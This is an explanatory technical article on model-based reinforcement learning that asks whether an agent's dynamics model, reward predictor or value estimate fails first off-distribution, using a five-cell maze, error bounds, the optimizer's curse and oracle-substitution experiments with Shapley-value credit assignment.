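# Which part of a model-based agent fails first off-distribution: dynamics, reward or value?

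## What are the learned parts of a model-based agent?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will do. It uses these predictions to compare courses of action before taking one, or to practice on imagined experience. Its learned parts include a dynamics model, which predicts the next situation, a reward model, which predicts the immediate reward, and a value function, which estimates the long-run worth of a situation. Any of them can fail when the agent meets something its training data did not cover. Knowing which fails first would tell a designer what to repair. It also bears on an argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. According to that argument, an agent's knowledge of the world carries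 over to new situations further than the objectives it has learned.

### A maze with five cells

A small maze, based on an example that Murphy (2024) uses in *Reinforcement Learning* to illustrate discounting, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its five cells, from left to right, are a dead end, A, B, C and the exit. The episode stops if the agent reaches the dead end. The *state* is the cell the agent is in, and the *actions* are a step left and a step right. The *reward* is 1 for entering the exit and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right"; it may also assign probabilities to the actions.

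The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts. The return from time t is the discounted sum of the rewards from then on:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes right earns a return of 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A. With γ = 0, only the last step into the exit earns a return, so an agent in A or B has no reason to prefer one direction. With γ = 1, an agent in B still has no reason to prefer one, because it can step left, turn around and collect the full reward. The *value* of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from that state if it follows the policy.

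### What goes in, what comes out, and what supplies the target

| Part | Input | Output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | State and action | Next state, or a probability for each possible next state | The next state that the agent recorded |
| Reward predictor | State and action | Immediate reward | The reward that the agent received |
| Value estimate | State | Total discounted future reward under some policy | A complete observed return, or some observed rewards plus another value estimate |
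| Policy prior | State | A probability for each action | Often the actions that a search preferred |

The transition model, which many papers call the dynamics model, has the simplest target. When the agent steps right from B and lands in C, training raises the probability that the model assigns to C. That step leads to C regardless of who takes it or why. The reward predictor also learns from what the agent observes, but useful observations can be scarce. In the corridor, only one of the six state-action pairs gives any reward.

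An agent cannot observe a value in a single step of experience. A value depends on both the state and the policy. With the same rules and rewards, cell B is worth 0.9 to an agent that always goes right and 0 to one that always goes left. Data from one policy therefore cannot simply be reused as value targets for another, whereas a step right from B leads to C whatever the agent's policy.

Murphy contrasts two ways of supplying the missing target. In Monte Carlo estimation the agent plays on to the end of the episode and uses the return it collected. This target contains no guesswork, but it is noisy, since it adds up many random rewards, and it arrives late. Temporal-difference learning instead updates the estimate after every step:

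V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state and η is the learning rate. The target r + γV(s′) contains the agent's own estimate for the next state, and training toward such a target is called *bootstrapping*. Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 0, η = 1, and the agent repeatedly walks right from A. The first walk changes only the estimate for C, which rises to 1. The second raises B to 0.9, and the third raises A to 0.81. Errors spread backward in the same way. If the estimate for C were 5, the next walk would set B to 4.5 and the one after that would set A to 4.05. In the corridor the error soon disappears, because every walk passes through C and collects the true reward there.

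Many agents combine the methods by adding up n observed rewards and using a value estimate for the rest. Bootstrapping is usually much more efficient than waiting for complete returns, but it passes along errors in the value estimates. Temporal-difference learning, which bootstraps, converges to the correct values under suitable conditions when the agent stores a separate number for each state, but Murphy warns that it may diverge with nonlinear function approximators such as neural networks.

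The policy prior is a learned guess about which actions are good. It guides a search before any lookahead, and in the systems below it learns from the results of that search.

### Three designs

Model-based agents differ in when they use the model. In decision-time planning, the agent compares possible futures before each action. In background planning, the agent trains a policy on imagined experience from the model, then acts from that policy. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) write in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that background planning, like model-free methods, results in a policy that is brittle on off-distribution experience at test time.

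MuZero is the best-known case of search with a learned model. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe it, one function turns past observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network. Another takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. A third returns a policy prior and a value. Before each move MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which consists of many short simulations. Each simulation descends a tree of imagined actions, adds one new state at the edge, uses the value estimate there in place of playing on, and passes the result back up to the root. On the way down, the search picks the action with the highest score, which in Murphy's simplified form is

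Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where Q is the average return found so far, P is the policy prior, N counts visits and c is a constant. An action with a low prior thus gets few simulations unless its returns turn out to be high. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. In training, the model predicts five steps ahead along recorded actions. Its rewards have to match the observed rewards, and its policy prior has to match the search's distribution over actions. Its values have to match the final result in board games, and in Atari an n-step target that bootstraps from the value the search computed. The hidden states have no target of their own. Hamrick and colleagues point out that the dynamics function learns solely through the predictions of reward, value and policy, which makes it a value-equivalent model, one that only has to support correct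 reward and value predictions. The clean contrast between an observed transition target and a partly self-made value target therefore weakens in MuZero: where the value target is off, the transition model trains on the mistake too.

Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, and its modern relative Dreamer learn from imagined experience. In the simple version of Dyna that Murphy sets out, the agent takes a real step, updates its value for that state and action, and stores the outcome as its model. It then draws state-action pairs it has already tried, looks up their stored outcomes, and applies the same update. Dreamer extends this idea to images and neural networks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which consists of a world model (the transition model, the reward predictor and an encoder that compresses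 images into codes), a critic that estimates values, and an actor that serves as the policy. Imagined trajectories start from replayed real experience and run for 16 steps. In the real environment, Dreamer samples its action from the actor without any lookahead. In the version that *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes, the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their errors cannot carry over into it. The transition model's target is the code that the encoder produces for the next image, so the target is only as informative as the encoder.

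Dreamer relies heavily on its critic. Its discount factor is 0.997, so for a steady stream of equal rewards, the first 16 steps make up only about 5 percent of the discounted total. The critic estimates the rest, and it learns from returns that contain its own predictions. Hafner and colleagues stabilize it by pulling it toward a slowly moving average of its earlier versions. They also train it on replayed real trajectories, with less than a third of the weight given to imagined ones.

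AlphaZero searches with given rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, supplied it with the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, so it needs neither a transition model nor a reward predictor. A single network produces a vector of move probabilities **p** and a value v, and training minimizes

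(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), **π** is the search's distribution over moves, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The value target is the final result, with no bootstrapping. It still depends on a policy, because AlphaZero plays both sides of its training games and v therefore estimates the result against an opponent like itself. The learned parts decide a great deal about what the search ever looks at: AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions per second, against 70 million for the champion program Stockfish, and lost none of 100 games to it. When AlphaZero misjudges a position, the fault lies in the value estimate, in the policy prior or in too short a search. The design resembles an oracle substitution, the replacement of a learned part with the true function, except that AlphaZero trains with the true rules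 from the start.

### Kinds of shift

Off-distribution states, actions or action sequences are those that were rare or absent in a part's training data. They can arise in quite different ways, and papers on the subject use terms such as "distributional shift" inconsistently. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, try to bring order by factoring a single step of interaction:

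p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s′|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s′)

The factors stand for the state, the agent's observation o of it, the action, the next state and the reward. Wibowo and colleagues call a change a shift only when it alters the mechanism behind at least one factor. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule cause no shift, however much the scene changes. If they start moving two cells per step, the dynamics have shifted.

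If an agent in the corridor always started in B or C during training and never stepped left, starting in A puts it in a new state but changes none of the rules. In the taxonomy, a change in where episodes start is a shift, separate from changes in dynamics and reward. Locking an invisible door between B and C changes the dynamics, and moving the prize from the exit to the dead end changes the reward. Mirroring the agent's camera, so that the left side of the corridor looks like the right, changes only the observations.

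Distribution shift can also occur when the environment stays the same. The data may come from an agent that always went right, while a search now evaluates steps to the left, or policy improvement may produce an agent that goes where the old one never did. Murphy notes that the policy may then query the model at a state for which no data exist, receive an unreliable prediction and learn the wrong thing from it. The usual remedy is to alternate between improving the policy and collecting fresh data with it, but an agent that must learn from a fixed dataset can't do this. Wibowo and colleagues exclude such coverage gaps from their definition because no mechanism in the environment has changed. The gaps are still central to comparing the learned parts, which have to generalize while the environment stays fixed.

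Whether a change counts as a new state or a new rule depends on what the state includes. Many video games generate a new level for each episode, and Murphy treats the level as a hidden parameter that governs dynamics and rewards. If the agent can see the walls of a new maze, the maze is a new state under the old rule that walls block movement. If it can't see them, the same step from the same cell now leads somewhere else, so the dynamics have changed from the agent's point of view.

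When a rule of the environment changes, the part that learned that rule becomes wrong by definition. If the door between B and C is locked, a transition model that learned the old corridor perfectly still predicts that a step right from B leads to C, while the reward predictor remains correct everywhere. If the prize is moved instead, the reward predictor fails and the transition model remains correct. Neither result shows how well the functions generalize, because the experimenter chose which one would fail. The value estimate is wrong in both cases, because values depend on both dynamics and rewards. A change in dynamics can also make the reward predictor wrong. If the locked door is between C and the exit, a step right from C no longer earns a reward, although the reward for entering the exit has not changed. A predictor whose only inputs are state and action still predicts that reward,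 because its predictions depend on the old movement rule. Mirrored observations do not allow a fair comparison either, because they corrupt the input to every part at once.

"Which part fails first?" is therefore a fair question only when the environment's rules stay fixed and the agent reaches unfamiliar states or actions, either from a new starting point or through its own search and learning. Even then, when the policy improves, the correct values change while the correct transitions and rewards stay the same. A value estimate that was exact for the old policy can thus be wrong for the new one without any failure to generalize, so a test of the estimate has to state which policy's returns it should predict.

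## How does an error in each part reach the decision?

A planner gives each course of action a single number, its estimated return. Errors in the transition model, the reward predictor and the value estimate all affect that number. The share each contributes depends on how large the errors are and how many steps the planner looks ahead.

### The estimate behind a plan

Take a planner that looks H steps ahead in an environment without randomness; H is called the *horizon*. The planner starts from the current state s_0 and considers a sequence of actions a_0, …, a_{H−1}. The transition model supplies the imagined states ŝ_1, …, ŝ_H, where the hat marks anything learned or imagined. The planner then picks the sequence with the highest value of

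Ĵ = r̂(ŝ_0, a_0) + γr̂(ŝ_1, a_1) + … + γ^{H−1} r̂(ŝ_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + γ^H V̂(ŝ_H)

The first H terms are predicted rewards for steps 0 to H−1. The last term is the value estimate at the final imagined state, which stands in for all rewards after the horizon. In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, an agent in A that plans two steps to the right gets no reward on the way, so its estimate is 0.81 · V̂(C). If it plans three steps, the imagined path reaches the exit, and the estimate no longer includes V̂(C).

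If the rewards, transitions and optimal value function are exact, and the rewards and values use the same discount factor, planning with any horizon H, even H = 1, finds the best action. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) argues from this that a truck's planner can use a short horizon if its value estimate at the end of the plan is reasonably good. When the transition model is learned, each extra step can also move the predicted states further from the real ones.

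### Deriving the bound

Let s_t be the state the same actions would lead to in the real environment, and let d_t be the distance between ŝ_t and s_t. The bound uses six more symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε_p | Largest distance between the predicted and the true next state, starting from the same state and action |
| ε_r | Largest error of the reward predictor |
| ε_V | Largest error of the value estimate |
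| L_p | The most by which one true step can stretch the distance between two states |
| L_r, L_V | The most by which the true reward or true value can change per unit of distance between states |

The three L's are *Lipschitz constants*, which measure how sensitive a function is to its input. The three ε's are errors at the states the model visits, since the planner feeds those states into the learned functions. A low average error on the training data does not bound the ε's if a plan leaves that data.

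State error comes first. After one step it is at most ε_p. At every later step the model makes a fresh error of at most ε_p, and the true dynamics stretch the existing gap by at most L_p, so d_{t+1} ≤ ε_p + L_p d_t. Unrolling this gives

d_t ≤ ε_p(1 + L_p + L_p² + … + L_p^{t−1})

The predicted reward at step t can now be wrong in two ways. The predictor may misjudge the imagined state, which costs at most ε_r, or it may judge that state correctly although the agent will really be somewhere else, which costs at most L_r d_t. The same holds for the value estimate at the end. Adding everything up with its discount, the estimate Ĵ differs from the plan's true return J by at most

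Σ γ^t(ε_r + L_r d_t) + γ^H(ε_V + L_V d_H), with the sum running from t = 0 to H−1.

J is the true rewards along the plan plus γ^H times the true value of the state it ends in. A transition error has no term of its own and affects the decision only by making the planner evaluate rewards and values at the wrong states.

If no plan's estimate is off by more than B, the chosen plan is at most 2B worse than the best plan, because the best plan may be underestimated by B and the chosen one overestimated by B. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, obtain the same factor of two for an agent that learns its whole policy inside an imperfect model. The 2B bound assumes that the search finds the plan with the highest estimate. If it doesn't, the gap between that estimate and the chosen plan's estimate adds to the possible loss. A poor policy prior does harm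 in this way because it keeps the search from considering good plans, even though it does not change Ĵ.

### How the horizon shifts the balance

Let γ = 0.99, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_V = 1, and let the dynamics be exact. At H = 5 the reward part of the bound is 0.049 and the value part is 0.951. At H = 50 they are 0.395 and 0.605. The total is 1 in both cases only because of the numbers chosen, since an error of 0.01 on every future reward has a discounted sum of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which equals ε_V. Looking further ahead would lower the total if ε_V were greater than 1 and raise it if ε_V were smaller.

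If the transition model has a small error, ε_p = 0.01, in an environment with L_p = 1.1, the bound on the state error is 0.061 at step 5 and about 11.6 at step 50. To calculate the effect on the estimate, we set L_r = 0.1 and L_V = 1.

| Contribution to the bound | H = 5 | H = 20 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the reward predictor | 0.049 | 0.182 | 0.395 |
| Error of the value estimate | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.605 |
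| State error, through the rewards | 0.011 | 0.324 | 7.47 |
| State error, through the value | 0.058 | 0.468 | 7.04 |

At 5 steps, the value estimate accounts for most of the bound. From 21 steps on, the transition model contributes more than the value estimate, and at 50 steps it contributes far more than everything else. Each learned part is equally accurate in all three columns, so which one dominates depends partly on the horizon.

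The result also depends on the environment. With L_p = 1, the state error grows by the same amount each step and reaches 0.5 at step 50. With L_p = 0.9, the true dynamics pull nearby states together, and the error never exceeds 0.1. The transition model then contributes about 0.36 at H = 50, and the value estimate again contributes the most error.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this result for random environments. They measure the distance between two distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. Their growth factor is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the model, because one can split the error at each step in either order. A smooth model can therefore keep the bound low even where the environment is more sensitive, as long as the model's one-step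 error is small everywhere. For deterministic linear dynamics the bound is tight, so errors can grow geometrically. How fast they grow in a trained agent such as MuZero has to be measured.

### Picking the plan that looks best

The bound applies to one plan at a time, but a planner compares many and keeps the one with the highest estimate. This favors plans whose value is overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they chose.

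Suppose that N plans are equally good and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of them is not. Its expected excess over the truth is

σ · N ∫ x Φ(x)^{N−1} φ(x) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The formula is a special case of one in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). With three plans the excess is 0.85σ. For larger N one can read it off a table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, which puts the expected gap between the highest and lowest draw at 3.078σ for N = 10 and 5.015σ for N = 100. By symmetry the highest draw accounts for half of the gap, so the planner overestimates its chosen plan by about 1.54σ with 10 plans and 2.51σ with 100.

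If the plans are equally good, the agent loses nothing by its choice but overestimates how good the chosen plan is. The overestimate tends to shrink when the plans' true values differ. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, replaced some faulty simulation results from their original paper.

The loss appears when errors are larger for some plans than for others, as is normal off-distribution. For example, suppose a planner compares one familiar plan, which is worth 2 and estimated exactly, with unfamiliar plans that are all worth 0 and have estimation errors with σ = 1. With 10 unfamiliar plans, the chance that at least one looks better than the familiar plan is about 21 percent. With 100, it is about 90 percent. Additional search can therefore make an agent act worse even when the estimates are no less accurate.

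Because of selection, the ε's have to cover the worst error among all the plans the search considers. When the search is wide, a typical error is a poor estimate of the worst one.

### What the published bounds add

A foundational result of this kind is the *simulation lemma*, which comes from work by Kearns and Singh on efficient exploration. It compares the value of one policy in the real environment with its value in a learned model that runs forever, so there is no value estimate at a horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr state it as

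|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

ε_R is the reward error, and ε_T is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true next-state probabilities. At γ = 0.99 with both errors at 0.01, the reward term is 1 and the transition term is 49.5. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this growth with the square of the horizon a major issue for model learning.

Part of the gap between the two terms arises because the usual proof is loose. It counts a fresh share of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. At ε_T = 0.1 the transition term is 495, although no return can exceed 100. If the rewards are exact, the tight bound that Lobel and Parr prove is 83 in that case and 33 when ε_T = 0.01. No general bound can be lower, because they construct an example that reaches this one. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state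 with a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no way out. This transition error acts like heavier discounting. Most environments are less extreme than this example.

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) analyze an agent that trains its policy on short rollouts, in which the policy runs inside the model for k steps from a real state. Their bound includes a term for distribution shift, ε_π, the distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data. In its first form, the bound is tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. This is because, with rewards of at most 1 and a common factor of 2 left out, each extra rollout step removes at most ε_π/(1−γ) from the bound and adds at least 2ε_π/(1−γ), however accurate the model was on its training data.

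Janner and colleagues did not accept this conclusion, because the bound assumes that a model's error grows as fast as the policy changes. They trained models on data from one policy and measured their error on policies from later in training. The error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly for models trained on more data. When the bound uses the measured error instead of the assumed one, a first step of rollout is worthwhile once the model's error under the new policy is smaller than ε_π. Their algorithm therefore uses short rollouts, and it learned from less data than earlier model-based methods.

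*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) isolates the effect of value error in planners that search before acting. With an exact model, an agent that plans H steps ahead loses at most 2γ^H ε_V/(1−γ^H) in the long run. At γ = 0.99 and ε_V = 1, this bound is 38.8 for H = 5 and 3.1 for H = 50. It falls much more steeply than the corresponding values for a single plan, 0.951 and 0.605, because the loss can recur each time the agent plans.

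Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, add a learned transition model but keep the true reward function. To simplify the proof, they also assume that the agent carries out all H planned actions before it plans again. Their bound has one term for model error and another for value error, which they read as a trade-off where lookahead helps if the value estimate is worse than the model. But the bound doesn't give a designer a finite horizon to stop at. If the largest possible value is set to R_max/(1−γ), where R_max is the largest reward, the model term simplifies to 2γε_m R_max/(1−γ)², where ε_m is the model's error in probability. This term doesn't depend on H. The value term still shrinks as H grows, so the bound is best with unlimited lookahead, whereas the first bound of Janner and colleagues was best with no model at all.

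### Why these bounds cannot rank the parts

Two correct theorems can imply opposite rankings of the parts because they bound the worst-case loss rather than estimate the actual loss. The choice of error measure alone can also change the apparent ranking. Several of these bounds measure transition error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Asadi and colleagues point out that two distributions that don't overlap are at the maximum distance of 1, however close their outcomes are. A deterministic model that places a robot's arm a millimeter off therefore counts as completely wrong. The Lipschitz version avoids this problem but needs L_p, L_r and L_V, which are seldom known for a real task. An ε_p of 0.01 is a distance and an ε_V of 0.01 is an amount of return, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which part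 is worse.

The errors are also hard to measure where they matter. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound in which the model terms grow with the horizon and the value term shrinks. They note that the model and value errors are usually unknown, so nobody can use the bound to compute the best horizon. Their method instead averages the estimates from all horizons, and relies less on the model as the value estimate improves. Their bound also combines dynamics error and cost error into one number, so it cannot separate them. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains another function to predict how much error will accumulate from each state, and adapts the horizon to that prediction. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) confines rollouts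 to a subset of states, so the worst case has to cover only that subset. The last two papers make the bounds more useful for choosing a rollout length, but neither compares the model with the reward predictor or the value estimate.

A bound would not account for the direction of the errors even if they were all known. If a value estimate is too high by 1 at every state, ε_V is 1 but the decision doesn't change, because every plan of the same length gains the same γ^H. In the corridor, an agent in A with a two-step horizon can put V̂(C) at 5 instead of 1, an error of 4, and still choose the correct plan. If it puts V̂(C) at 0.8, an error of only 0.2, it instead chooses to step right and then back to A, because that plan scores 0.656 against 0.648.

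Errors can also cancel within a plan. If the 50 reward errors in the first worked example were independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, their discounted sum would have a standard deviation of only 0.056, compared with the worst case of 0.395. They would not cancel if the reward predictor made the same mistake at every step. The value estimate enters only once, so its error is not averaged out.

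Finally, the bound treats the three ε's as separate, but training often links them. A critic that learns from imagined experience, as in Dreamer, can pick up the transition model's mistakes, which would then count toward ε_V. In MuZero even the state error is hard to define, because the hidden states have no true counterparts to compare them with. One can still compare the rewards and values MuZero predicts along a sequence of actions with the real ones, but a discrepancy could come from the dynamics function or from the function applied to its output.

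## How can a failure be traced to one part?

Oracle substitution can show which part caused a particular failure, which error bounds cannot do. The experimenter replaces the learned dynamics, reward or value function with the function the agent was supposed to learn, then measures how much of the lost return comes back. This requires access to the function being substituted.

### The procedure

The experimenter trains an agent, freezes its weights and chooses a set of unfamiliar situations, such as starting positions that never occurred in training. The agent first acts in these situations using only its learned parts, which gives the baseline. The experimenter then replaces the transition model with the true dynamics and runs the agent again from the same positions, with the same search budget and random seeds. The experimenter does the same for the reward predictor and the value estimate,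 first replacing each alone and then replacing parts together, for a total of eight combinations including the baseline.

The same runs are needed on the training distribution. Suppose replacing the learned value estimate with true values adds 30 points of return under the shift and 6 on the training distribution. The estimate was then already imperfect before the shift, and only the other 24 points reflect a failure to generalize.

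### What counts as the truth

To test the transition model, researchers usually replace it with a simulator, which supplies the true dynamics. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this with LeWM, an agent that receives an image of a goal and searches for actions that lead there. LeWM encodes each image as a list of numbers and predicts how this code changes. To replace the predictor, they copied the current simulator state into a second simulator, ran each candidate action sequence there, and passed the final image through the agent's own frozen encoder. The rest of the planner therefore received codes in the format it was built for.

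An experimenter can check the reward predictor directly against the environment's reward function. But many environments return a reward only after a real step, so the experimenter must be able to set the simulator to any state the agent imagines.

True values are the hardest to obtain because they depend on a policy. We can estimate them by running that policy many times in the real environment and averaging the returns. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, stopping each run after 500 steps leaves out at most 0.66 of a maximum return of 100. But MuZero's Atari search evaluates about 50 new states per move, so 100 runs from each would take 5,000 runs for a single move. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well MuZero's model predicts a policy's value over only 5 to 10 steps, by comparing the discounted rewards that the model predicted with those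 that the environment gave.

In a small game or maze, one can compute exact values by working backward from the end. These are usually the values of perfect play, whereas the agent learned to predict returns under its own, weaker policy. Giving the agent these values corrects its mistakes but also adds knowledge it was never trained to learn. Correcting values only at states where they are suspected to be wrong takes less computation. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a small test environment.

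Experimenters can replace a policy prior with a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike. This component swap doesn't use an oracle, because a policy prior is meant to reduce search and has no single true version.

### Dividing the credit

For example, an agent might earn a return of 40 under a shift when all its parts are learned. Replacing the learned dynamics with the true dynamics raises the return to 45, replacing the learned values with the true values raises it to 70, and replacing both raises it to 95.

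| Order of replacement | Credit to dynamics | Credit to value |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, then value | 45 − 40 = 5 | 95 − 45 = 50 |
| Value, then dynamics | 95 − 70 = 25 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Average | 15 | 40 |

Of the 55 points recovered, 5 come from true dynamics alone, 30 from true values alone, and 20 appear only when both are in place. Replacing the dynamics therefore recovers 5 points if it is done before the values are replaced and 25 if it is done after. While the values are wrong, better predictions mostly lead the planner to the right states, but it still scores those states wrongly.

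The average over all orders is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. If v(S) is the return when the parts in the set S are true, part i out of n receives

φ_i = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out part i. The credits always add up to the total recovery, here 15 + 40 = 55. In the case of two parts, the formula simply splits the 20 shared points equally.

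This split is a convention. A designer who can repair only one part should compare 5 with 30. One who has already repaired the value estimate can expect another 25 from repairing the dynamics. Replacing parts only one at a time can also miss the cause. If the return stayed at 40 after either single replacement but rose to 95 after both, testing each part separately would wrongly suggest that neither was at fault.

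You et al. ran an experiment of this kind on LeWM. LeWM has no value estimate, but its planner scores the last imagined state by the straight-line distance between that state's code and the goal's, which plays a similar role. They replaced the predictor, and they replaced this distance with a path cost, the length of the shortest route through codes of training images. Only the predictor's replacement is an oracle, because the path cost is better than the straight-line distance but not exact. The table gives the percentage of goals reached and the Shapley averages calculated from their results.

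| Task and steps to the goal | Nothing replaced | True predictor | Path cost | Both | Credit to predictor | Credit to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, 75 | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 | 0.5 | 75.5 |
| PushT, 50 | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 | 19 | 22 |
| Cube, 100 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 | 15.5 | 27.5 |

In Two-Room, where a point has to pass through a doorway, replacing the learned predictor with the true one lowered success as long as the planner used the straight-line cost. Testing only that replacement would have made the learned predictor's errors look helpful. The starts and goals came from the training episodes, so the experiment shows how to separate the predictor's effect from the cost's but does not test distribution shift.

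Small differences in success rate may be noise. With 100 episodes and success near 50 percent, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. You et al. reduced this noise by comparing results for the same start and goal under both conditions. Even so, in PushT at 100 steps, the true predictor's gain of 8 points under the path cost has a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 18.

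### When the search looks guilty

Failures can remain after a learned part is replaced with the true one, and the planner's search may be the cause. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave LeWM's planner the true dynamics. Success fell from 87.7 to 85.5 percent in Two-Room and rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent in Cube. They attributed most of the remaining failures to the search. In 86 of 87 failed Two-Room episodes and 127 of 139 failed Cube episodes, none of the action sequences in the planner's logged samples reached the goal. When some did, one of them almost always had the lowest cost.

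This evidence doesn't rule out the cost as the cause of the failure. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, samples new ones around them and repeats this 30 times. A misleading cost can steer the samples away from the goal long before the last round. Checking the ranking of successful sequences tests the cost only near the goal, where You et al. found it reliable. In their Two-Room example, the cost's rank correlation with the true path length was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal and −0.17 over the whole maze.

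A failure can appear in one part of an agent but be caused by another. When Gao and colleagues changed the cost function but kept the same search budget, success in Two-Room at 50 steps rose from 65 to 100 percent. With the straight-line cost, using four times as many samples raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task. The test protocols differ, and Gao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the original cost and budget. For Two-Room, though, the cost function is a more convincing explanation of the failures than the search budget.

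### Three meanings of "breaks first"

Experiments alone can't settle what it means for a part to fail "first". The first part to fail could be the one whose prediction error rises earliest as the agent moves away from its training data. It could also be the one that lowers the agent's return at the smallest shift, which one can test by keeping that part learned and replacing all the others with their true versions. Or it could be the one that recovers the most return at a given shift when replaced with its true version.

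Suppose an experimenter moves an agent's starting point away from the training data in four steps, with these results:

| Part | Error first rises | First costs return | Return recovered at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | Step 1 | Step 3 | 10 |
| Value estimate | Step 2 | Step 2 | 15 |
| Reward predictor | Step 3 | Step 4 | 40 |

The transition model is the first to make errors, but its earliest ones are in background details that don't affect reward. The value estimate goes wrong a step later and is the first to change the agent's decisions, immediately reversing some close ones. The reward predictor fails last but is the first to affect a whole episode, when it predicts a prize's reward for an unfamiliar object and the agent spends the episode collecting it.

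Prediction error is the easiest of the three to measure, but it can be a poor guide to performance. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines four trained versions of a planner that, like LeWM, measures distance between codes. It reports that the more accurate a version's predictor was, the less often it reached distant goals. Success instead rose with the quality of the distance measure.

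*Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026) compared different sizes of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model and a value estimate, on a simulated running task. Return had a rank correlation of only −0.30 with reward error and −0.10 with the Bellman residual, which is the gap between a value estimate and its own bootstrapped target. A small residual shows only that the value estimates agree with one another, and they can agree while all being wrong. Neither comparison varied the distance from the training data, but both show why a rise in error cannot be used as a measure of lost return.

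The best measure of which part fails first is the smallest shift at which each part's errors lower return. A single swap cannot establish the order, however large its effect, so the experimenter has to repeat the swaps at several distances from the training data.

### What can go wrong with a swap

Parts that were trained together may not work with a replacement. MuZero's value function takes hidden states from its own dynamics function, and no simulator produces those. Encoding the simulator's images gives the right format but not necessarily the right distribution. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports that a learned cost has to train on imagined codes rather than codes of real images, because the planner scores imagined ones. A swap that gives such a cost codes of real images therefore puts it off-distribution. One warning sign is a drop in return in familiar situations after the true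 part replaces a learned one.

He et al. removed MuZero's value network from the search so that the results would not depend on it, and estimated values with random rollouts instead. They ran the search with both the learned model and the true model, and tried each with MuZero's own prior and a uniform prior. But the rollouts ran inside the model, so changing the model also changed the value estimates.

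A simulator can also give the planner information that no learned model could have. Hamrick et al. note that their simulator for Ms. Pacman revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, so the measured gains from this swap may be too high. If a copied simulator includes the state of its random number generator, the planner can foresee chance events. A fairer test would draw the hidden details at random from those consistent with what the agent has observed. You et al. removed one hidden detail by setting all initial velocities to zero, since a single image doesn't show them.

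The simulator used as ground truth may also be faulty. In PushT, Gao et al. found that old contact data remained in the physics engine after they restored a saved state, which invalidated one set of results. A later workaround changed the physics so much that the original agent's success rate fell from 94 to 30 percent, so they left the task out of their comparison. You et al. avoided the problem by resetting the simulator and replaying every action since the start of the episode.

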